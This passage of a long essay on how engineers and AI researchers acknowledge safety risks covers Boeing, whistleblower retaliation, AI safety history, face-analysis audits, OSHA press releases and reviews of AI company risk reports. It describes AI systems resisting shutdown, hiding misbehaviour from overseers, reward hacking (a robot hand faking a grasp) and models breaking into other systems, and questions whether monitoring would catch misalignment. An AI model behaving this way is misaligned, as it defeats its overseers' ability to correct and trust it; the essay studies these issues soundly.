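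The pressure had continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the blowout. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed someone who checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

Boeing nevertheless began 2026 with more freedom than it had two years earlier. The FAA had capped MAX production at 38 a month after the blowout, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. The agency had also let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for its own aircraft, and had renewed until 2028 the company's authority to do checks on the agency's behalf. In November 2025, a federal judge dismissed the criminal case over the two crashes at the government's request. Outsiders can easily follow production rates and certificates, but knowing how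 that 39% has changed would be more useful, and Boeing has not published a comparable survey.

### Retaliation, protection and rewards

Estimates of how often employers retaliate vary widely. In surveys of federal employees by the US Merit Systems Protection Board in 1992 and 2010, about a third of those identified by others as the source of a report said they had suffered threats or reprisals. In an Australian survey of public servants published in 2008, 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association, put the retaliation rate for US workers who reported misconduct at 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020.

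The last two figures probably reflect changes in who answered and how the survey defined retaliation, since employers can't have become nearly twice as vindictive in three years. All these surveys also depend on what employees believe, and a poor appraisal after a complaint may or may not be retaliation. The government surveys are more consistent and suggest that roughly a fifth to a third of people who report wrongdoing suffer retaliation.

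The risk is much higher for people whose cases become public. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed substantially. Managers at Thiokol reassigned Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, who had argued from Florida against the launch, after they testified about Challenger. The commission's chairman objected publicly, and the company later put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Colleagues shunned Boisjoly, and he left the company.

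Legal protection has a mixed record. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. Richard Moberly found that in its first three years, employees who complained of retaliation won only 3.6% of the initial decisions. Some complaints were surely weak, but officials also rejected many on narrow legal grounds. Broader protection seems to have worked better. Matthew Johnson and colleagues found that workplaces became safer in American states whose courts began to let workers sue over retaliatory firing. This finding is more relevant to engineers because it concerns harm to people rather than the outcome of complaints.

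Rewards appear to bring more people forward. Someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. These rewards are most common in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. The gap is large, though health care may differ in other ways.

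After the ignition-switch scandal, Congress created a similar reward for employees of car companies. NHTSA made the first payment in 2021, more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was slow to recall faulty engines. Hyundai had fired him. The reward is a share of penalties above $1 million, so it depends on a defect that the government can already punish. An engineer in Boisjoly's position, who warns of an accident that hasn't happened and can't quantify the danger, would probably get nothing.

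Companies may themselves benefit from such reports. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million reports made to American companies' internal hotlines. Firms that received more reports later faced about 7% fewer lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements. Well-run firms may attract more reports, so the hotlines may not explain the whole difference. Still, managers have less reason to worry when reports increase, as they did at Boeing in 2024, than when they receive none.

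## AI researchers asked to admit a risk, from 2014

Around 2014, AI researchers came under pressure to acknowledge a danger in machines that nobody had built yet. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, by contrast, could show their managers photographs of blackened grease from earlier flights. The AI researchers' critics feared that a highly capable AI system might be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue aims its developers did not intend, and that the developers might then be unable to correct it or switch it off.

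The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which ends up turning the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. Limiting the number of paperclips may not help. Burden et al. (2023) explain in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that a machine told to make a million paperclips and then stop can never be completely sure of its count, so it has a reason to keep recounting and to take over more and more resources to do so.

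The idea behind the example is called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and requires the machine to stay switched on. Systems with very different goals would therefore tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, even if nobody had designed them to fear death.

Researchers call a system "corrigible" if its overseers can easily correct it. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues showed why it is hard to make a machine corrigible by adjusting its rewards. Suppose a machine earns 10 points for finishing its work. It has a reason to prevent people from switching it off if that earns it less than 10, and to provoke them into doing so if that earns it more. Setting both rewards to 10 would still give it a reason to take large risks. It could take a gamble with an even chance of 20 points or nothing and get itself switched off whenever it lost,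 for an average of 15 points.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, thought the argument from instrumental convergence proved less than it seemed. Nearly all combinations of open and closed windows on an airliner leave at least one window open, but airliners fly with every window closed because designers make sure of it. AI developers might also avoid the dangerous designs, even if most possible designs are dangerous. Burden et al. reply that this depends on developers seeing the bad behaviour while their systems are still weak, and that a system good at deception might hide it. A careful researcher in 2014 could have accepted that the problem was possible without thinking it likely.

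### Bridges that stay up

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted his colleagues to treat the problem as part of their job. He points out that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because to them that is what building a bridge means. Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team at the AI company DeepMind, later made much the same comparison.

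Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and its first edition already had a section called "What if we do succeed?" In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he also gave a commercial reason for working on the problem, which was that people would be put off buying household robots if one found the fridge empty and cooked the cat for the children's dinner. He suggested that a machine could learn what people value by watching them. For example, if someone gets up every morning, runs a noisy grinder and then seems happy, the machine should infer that they like coffee.

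The bridge comparison explains well who should be responsible, but it makes the work sound more settled than it was. Bridge designers can calculate the load on a beam, and they learned some of what they know from collapses. After the Tay Bridge in Scotland blew down in 1879, killing everyone on a passing train, British engineers began to design for much stronger winds. AI researchers had no comparable theory, and Russell was worried about a failure that people might not survive to learn from.

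Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, answered that the right time to start depends on both how long a solution will take and when the danger will arrive. If astronomers saw an asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would wait forty-nine years to begin preparing. Russell thought AI development was more like a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

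Ng's remark was still defensible for someone who thought such machines were a century away, since early work on a distant technology may turn out to be useless. But faster progress in AI has made that forecast much harder to defend.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, compared the warnings to weavers' fear of mechanical looms. He complained that the warnings left out the lives AI could save on the roads and in hospitals. Russell replied that nobody accuses nuclear safety engineers of being against electricity. He added that the world had lost much of the benefit it might have had from nuclear power because of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

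Etzioni also had some evidence from a 2016 poll of fellows of the main American AI society, to which 80 replied. A quarter thought that machines would never greatly surpass people in practically every field, and another two thirds thought it would take more than 25 years. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had asked when such machines would arrive, not whether the risk deserved attention.

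### The Puerto Rico letter

In January 2015 about 80 AI researchers, business leaders and academics from other fields met in Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out and let nobody share another guest's remarks without permission, so that people could speak candidly. By contrast, the AEC's hearings on reactor cooling were public, and lawyers questioned reluctant engineers under oath.

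The meeting led to an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists the first seventy or so signatories, including the president of the main American AI society, a research director at Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind. More than five thousand people eventually signed, by the Future of Humanity Institute's count.

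The organisers thought they had changed researchers' minds. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review*, few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting, and essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. But signing the letter didn't commit them to much, since even Mr. Topaz could have agreed that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". People who accept an invitation to such a meeting are also probably easier to persuade than their colleagues.

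Unlike Topaz's lunches, the letter came with a list of work to do, and money to pay for it soon followed. The list, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), gave examples of useful research and was later published in a journal. Elon Musk, who had attended the meeting, promised $10 million for grants. About 300 research groups had applied by the end of March, and that summer 37 projects shared about $7 million. Because researchers tend to work on what gets funded, the applications show that many groups were willing to work on the problem if somebody paid them, but not that they had become worried about it.

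### Concrete problems

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The six worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and wrote for colleagues who found talk of superintelligence too speculative. They defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and argued that people could study accidents without settling debates about the distant future. They described five problems, using a cleaning robot as their example.

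| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess, or switch off its own camera, so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a mobile phone, because asking a person about every object would take too long |
| Safe exploration | Try out a new mopping method by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
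| Distributional shift | Use habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

A graduate student can build a small simulated robot, measure how often it breaks the vase, and publish a method that makes it do so less often. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind published a set of simple grid games for testing such methods. The same year a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and his co-author Paul Christiano, worked on the oversight problem. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. A program learned to predict these choices and rewarded the robot based on its predictions. The robot learned to do backflips after about 900 comparisons. In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

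OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT to follow instructions. The safety technique thus helped make a very successful product, which encouraged wider use of the technique but makes it hard to say how much of the later work on it was safety work.

To achieve this, the paper left out the risk of a machine that can't be switched off. A robot that breaks vases is much less alarming, and a researcher could spend a career on that problem without ever acknowledging the other. Coral's warning about messages that please the listener partly applies here, but the paper did call for technical work, and researchers did some of it.

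Outsiders and insiders both contributed to this change. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, neither of them an AI researcher by training, had developed many of the arguments, and Musk paid for the first large round of grants. Among AI researchers, Russell had been raising the question for twenty years, but it took people who trained neural networks for a living to turn it into experiments. Similarly, in the anaesthetists' campaign, a television programme caused alarm, and Cooper and Pierce supplied the studies and the committee.

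The resulting field was small. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that AI safety research, broadly defined, had roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022 but still made up only about 2% of all AI research.

### A compulsory paragraph

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible consequences for society. Computer scientists had been asking for something like this since at least 2018, when a group led by Brent Hecht proposed that reviewers expect papers to discuss harms as well as benefits.

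The rule required little of authors, who could write that the statement didn't apply if they thought their work had no such consequences. Reviewers could refer papers for ethical review, and the organisers reported rejecting four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and found that authors had put very different amounts of effort into them. They concluded that the conference had given authors too little guidance and too little reason to take the task seriously. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample closely and found discussions of bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, some detailed and others vague enough to fit many other papers. Neither study could establish whether writing a statement changed anyone's research, because every author had to write one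 and so there was no comparison group.

In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. One item asked whether the authors had discussed possible negative effects on society, and answering "no" was not in itself a reason for rejection. Other items covered practical matters, such as whether other people could reproduce the results. The checklist was easier to complete honestly than the statement, but also easier to complete without thinking. Both versions fit Meyer and Rowan's argument, because they gave the conference a procedure to point to but hardly ever affected which papers it accepted. The statements may still have prompted some authors to think about a harm for the first time. Requiring them from only half the authors, chosen at random, would have been a better test of whether they had this effect.

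### The statement of 2023 and the surveys

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, acknowledgement became much more common. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign it, but in May they signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. The statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed too.

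The statement acknowledged the most extreme version of the risk but called for no specific action. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, complains that the company heads paid "at least lip service" to safety by signing, and then kept racing one another. The signatures still helped critics, who could afterwards quote the companies' own leaders, and made it harder to dismiss the worry as one held only by outsiders.

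Some people thought the statement did harm by drawing attention away from biased or intrusive systems already in use. An editorial in *Nature* that June urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, objected that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and argued that a danger to the whole species should be at least that unlikely. By that reasoning, people who want to set the danger aside must show that it is extremely unlikely, much as NASA should have asked for proof that Challenger was safe.

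Price's rule is a sound reason to investigate, but it isn't a guide to what to do next. People can imagine a remote catastrophe for almost any technology, so applying the rule still requires evidence that the risk isn't negligible. The fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from present-day harms has little support so far. Häggström cites one study that found interest in present-day harms rising after the 2023 letters, and an experiment in which people who had read about extinction became more willing to support action on ordinary harms. He considers neither conclusive.

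Surveys suggest that many researchers had changed their minds before the statement. The research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI conferences whether society should give safety research a higher priority. In 2016, 49% said it should. The figure rose to 69% in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and was about 70% in 2023. Of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, thought there was at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The people who answered may have been more worried than those who didn't, but this could have affected every round, so the rise is probably real.

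Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked more closely at what such acknowledgement means. He surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, and asked whether they agreed with statements about AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed |
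|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

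In the survey, 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's summary gives 78%), and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks. The figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, but agreeing with the first commits someone to little, so the 77% is weak evidence of a consensus.

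Many respondents also knew little about the arguments. According to the summary, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew the idea well or fairly well and 63% had at most heard the term. Those who knew it were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was only 0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who were already worried may also have been more likely to read about the subject.

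Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. The safety researchers came mostly from a fellowship programme he belonged to. His survey is therefore better evidence of which opinions go together than of how common they are. AI has also progressed so fast since then that the answers placing AGI far in the future are probably out of date.

### How bluntly to say it

People who believe AI is dangerous differ on how to discuss it with those who don't. Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks most people who see the danger are too timid. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that speakers who seem embarrassed by a belief teach their listeners to look down on it. He describes a dinner at which his companions cautiously told an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much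 more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps within a few years.

Soares wants people to name the danger they actually believe in, but not to be rude about it. He thinks they can do this and still leave the listener free to disagree. His evidence comes mainly from requests for endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly. But most people working in AI, whose acknowledgement would matter most for safety work, declined to comment.

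A friend of Soares helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it had been too mild, because a bill that mainly required annual reports didn't sound like a response to a threat of extinction. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

One commenter on his essay agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, but thought it a mistake to treat a disputed claim as obvious. Listeners may feel that the speaker takes them for idiots, and they find it harder to ask why anyone would believe the claim. Others go further and warn that researchers take any claim that their work might cause harm as a personal attack. Russell saw some of this defensiveness in a 2016 report in which leading AI researchers said that superhuman robots were probably not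 even possible. He attributed it to "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field against attack. This is a guess about their motives, and calling colleagues tribal is unlikely to make them less defensive.

Another view is that most engineers take their moral priorities from their community, so a better argument won't help until the community's opinion has changed. One researcher who had worked in a large technology company's AI laboratory found that raising the risk at lunch was bad manners. It distracted people from their work, implied that the work was harmful, and marked the speaker as a member of an odd subculture. The same colleagues took fairness and bias seriously because people they respected already did. Baum's intrinsic measures, such as building norms among colleagues and choosing messengers they respect, are meant for this situation.

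The little direct evidence slightly favours Baum. Vael Gates interviewed around a hundred AI researchers in 2022 and found that they preferred technical material written by people in their own field. Field gave each of his respondents one of four texts to read. An excerpt from Russell got the best ratings, ahead of a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. None of the texts, which included an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction, clearly changed anyone's opinions. But only 87 people reached that part of the study, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. It also tested only a few minutes' reading, whereas the AI Impacts figures changed over six years.

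### Whether bridge-building methods carry over

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses what a researcher who accepts Russell's comparison should do in practice. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to be a physicist at an engineering firm where his colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. He was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had said that people worried about extinction were foolish to reject the safety practices of other engineers. Achiam wanted AI developers to write hundreds of pages specifying how their systems should behave.

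Byrnes's colleagues first wrote down exactly what a device had to do, and in what heat, vibration and radiation. They then built a model that predicted the whole device's performance from the properties of its parts, including the chance that each part would fail. During tests they took many measurements to compare with the model, because a device can pass a test for reasons its designers don't understand. Any mismatch pointed to something they had overlooked. The solar instrument worked on its first real use, although nobody could test it on a flight into the sun beforehand.

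Byrnes thinks the first step fails for AGI. Suppose someone wants an AI system to found and run a company as successfully as Jeff Bezos ran Amazon. Nobody in 1994 could have written a specification for that job, because it came to include running a kind of cloud computing business that didn't exist yet. The system would be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought of.

A developer might specify only what the system must never do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that a capable system would find loopholes in any list of forbidden actions. If the system could be relied on to follow the spirit of the list, one line would be enough. Nobody knows how to meet his colleagues' standard for guaranteeing that a system will follow either the letter or the spirit of such a list.

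But he also thinks these methods are the minimum for anything that has to work the first time. Developers can test an AI system safely only while it lacks the power to do great harm, so its first real opportunity to seize power will come under untested conditions. He concludes that somebody will have to find an equivalent of the engineers' methods, probably one that deals with a system's motives instead of its individual actions. He admits he doesn't know what it would look like, and he doubts any AI company has the time or the culture to do it.

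One reader broadly agreed with Byrnes but said his view may seem counterintuitive because companies already do much of their safety work on chatbots by writing long specifications, which grow as the models improve. Another reader recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, who wrote about boilers and the Therac-25. Her approach starts from outcomes that must not happen and works back to the conditions that would allow them, so it doesn't require a description of everything the system should do. This seems promising because developers can at least use it to find where they need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the AI system behaving well.

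A third reader suggested using many AI systems to check one another. If each misbehaved independently once in a thousand times, two would fail together only once in a million. But copies of the same model are likely to share the same faults, just as Challenger's two O-rings were exposed to the same cold. Byrnes similarly distinguishes reliability from robustness. A car may work 99.99% of the time on a dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain, and nobody has yet made a language model that users can't trick into breaking its rules.

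### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Since researchers lack the kind of model Byrnes's colleagues used, they measure safety mostly with benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, examined whether these benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They gave dozens of language models ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and combined each model's results into one capability score. Then they calculated how closely the models' results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

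Scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8, and a test of moral judgement gave a similar result. A company could therefore improve its score on such a benchmark just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren's group called this "safetywashing". However, resistance to users' attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers was largely unrelated to capability, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

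A benchmark that correlates highly with general ability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the cause. But the correlation means that the improvement would probably have happened anyway, so it isn't a reason to credit a safety team or to move money away from problems that larger models don't solve. The study doesn't show that anyone set out to mislead. A researcher can choose a benchmark in good faith, watch the scores rise every year and conclude that the field is making progress. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a new safety benchmark first report how closely it correlates with general ability.

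## Naming products and companies that fail safety tests, from 2018

Researchers who test commercial products often publish the results without naming the makers. That spares them a quarrel with the companies, but customers can't tell which products to avoid. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft's research division published error rates for three face-analysis programs and named the makers, including Microsoft. A second round of tests six months later gave some evidence on whether naming a company gets it to fix a fault.

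### Error rates for darker-skinned women

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The photo collections researchers normally used for such tests contained mostly light-skinned men, so a program could do badly on darker-skinned women and still get a high overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru put together 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. About 45% were women, and about 46% had darker skin on a scale that dermatologists use.

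In May 2017 the researchers ran the photographs through programs sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. None misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but two misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women. In December the researchers sent each company the results with all company names removed. They published the names in February 2018, much as software researchers do when a disclosure deadline expires.

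In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added programs from Amazon and from Kairos, a small American company.

| Company | Named in February 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 16.97% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.10% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.52% |
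| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.50% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.37% |

All three named companies had cut their error rates by at least half. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates about as high as the named companies' had been a year earlier. If general progress in face analysis explained the drop, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too.

Amazon and Kairos may have improved, since nobody had tested them in 2017 and their error rates could have been higher then. The researchers also tested only five companies and did not choose them at random. They picked Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first test. Kairos's founder had acknowledged the problem and described a personal connection to it as a minority founder, yet the company's product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned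 women.

It is also hard to say how much of the effect came from the newspapers. IBM released its new version 66 days after the private warning and two weeks after the results became public, so it must have done most of the work before publication. Microsoft and Megvii took about six months. IBM may have hurried because it knew publication was coming, or it may have been planning the update anyway.

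IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence. A customer who relied on the company's figure would have underestimated how often the program failed.

When Raji and Buolamwini published their test results for Amazon's software in January 2019, Amazon disputed them. Eticas Foundation's *Gender and racial bias across facial recognition systems* contrasts this with the other three companies' promises to improve. Amazon said the researchers had used an out-of-date version, and that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to an identity, which is what police wanted the software for. The second point is correct, but when a US government laboratory tested 189 matching programs later that year, some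 wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

Amazon stopped selling the software to police in June 2020, initially for a year. Shareholders and civil rights groups had been citing the audit for some time, but the pause came during nationwide protests over police violence, and IBM and Microsoft made similar announcements that week. The audit probably helped make face recognition a target of the protests, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the protests themselves.

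### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The best causal evidence on publicity and safety comes from American workplaces. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied press releases by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces. OSHA and its state counterparts reach fewer than 1% of workplaces in a year, so most employers can expect to go a long time without an inspection.

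In 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. A few regions already had such a rule. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. In April 2009, for example, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and the town's newspaper reported the missing guardrails and unsafe wiring the same day.

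The cutoff created something close to an experiment. An employer with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but was far more likely to end up in the newspaper. OSHA had not announced the rule publicly, so employers had no reason to bargain for a penalty just below the cutoff. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterwards at other workplaces near employers just above the cutoff and near those just below it.

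After a press release about a workplace's penalty, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Serious accidents fell too, which suggests that employers were doing more than preparing for inspections. The publicity seems to have had a larger effect than an inspection, which reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by up to 48%, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the study.

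Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as one press release. The effect is this large because one story reaches many employers. In slides from 2022, Johnson reports that workplaces up to 50 kilometres away improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them, so 210 inspections would correspond to about 280 workplaces. The total is less certain than the local effect, since Johnson's 2017 draft put it at 40 or more, but even 40 inspections would be a large effect for one press release.

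After a press release, workplaces in areas with strong unions improved a lot, including those with no union of their own, while workplaces in areas with weak unions showed no improvement. Johnson found this both when measuring union strength by the share of workers in the county who belonged to a union and when measuring it by whether state law let workers avoid paying union fees. The 2022 slides make a weaker claim, that the effect was "much larger" where more workers belong to unions. They also report larger effects in places with healthy local newspapers.

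Johnson's explanation is that workers used the stories to demand safer conditions or higher pay, and that employers gave in where workers had some power. If employers had improved because the stories reminded them that inspectors exist, those in weak-union areas should have improved as well. Union strength was not assigned at random, and areas with strong unions also differ in their industries and politics, so this part of the study is weaker than the comparison around the cutoff. It does fit the finding that workplaces became safer in states that let workers sue over retaliatory firing.

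This suggests that bad publicity about a company helps its engineers most when they can make it hard for managers to ignore them. An engineer with scarce skills may have that power without a union. BART's three engineers had little of it, while a leading AI researcher can usually get an offer from a competitor. But an engineer who takes the offer can no longer insist on a repair, whereas a union bargains for people who stay. The workers in Johnson's study were also at risk themselves, since they might fall where a guardrail was missing. An unsafe AI system mostly endangers other people, so its engineers have less personal reason to use whatever power they have.

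Johnson's result seems to conflict with the face-analysis audit, in which the unnamed companies lagged behind the named ones. One likely reason is that OSHA kept issuing press releases and could name any nearby employer next, while Amazon had no particular reason to expect that two academics would repeat their test and add its product. If that explains the difference, ratings should work better when they appear regularly and cover every company.

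### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico meeting on AI safety, began grading AI companies in December 2024. A panel of outside experts grades each company on areas such as testing, published safety plans and preparation for much more capable systems. Between the first edition and the third, in December 2025, OpenAI rose from D+ to C+, Google DeepMind from D+ to C, Meta from F to D and Anthropic from C to C+. In both 2025 editions, no company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of systems as capable as people.

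These rises are hard to interpret because the panel and the criteria changed between editions, and the graders rely mostly on what companies publish or tell them. A company can therefore raise its grade by writing down a policy it already had. This is useful to outsiders and acknowledges the safety problem, but it needn't involve any new safety work. Companies get their lowest marks on the hardest technical problem, where publishing a document helps least.

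A Stanford group's transparency index, which scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models, shows that such ratings can increase disclosure but that the gains may not last. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, partly because the researchers contacted the companies, which then disclosed information they had never published before. In the 2025 edition, the average fell to about 40. Some of the fall reflects stricter criteria and the inclusion of more companies, but several companies had also become more secretive.

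In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on how well they had kept the safety promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on preventing theft of the files that contain their models. The group could count only public information, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, so the zeros reflect a lack of public evidence and may overstate the neglect.

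A company can also change its safety promises, as Anthropic did in the 2026 version of its safety policy. It dropped a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included this in a public list of nine criticisms of the company in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled three of the nine better, including a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. He defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters against biological weapons. The reply was more detailed than critics usually receive in public, but it did not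 restore the commitment.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Graders who read only published documents can miss what a company leaves out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has seen some of this unpublished information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its first joint assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside AI companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in early 2026. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk reports.

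In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early that year, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey was small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of any report of the model automating a whole field.

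Anthropic published its next report in August, raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models are probably not hiding strong abilities, that the misbehaviour the company knows about would do little harm, and that severe misbehaviour it doesn't know about is unlikely. The report adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch much of what remained.

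In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They had much less faith in the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

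METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating "low" for different reasons, and METR's reason will stop applying as models improve. A reader who saw only the rating would miss both points.

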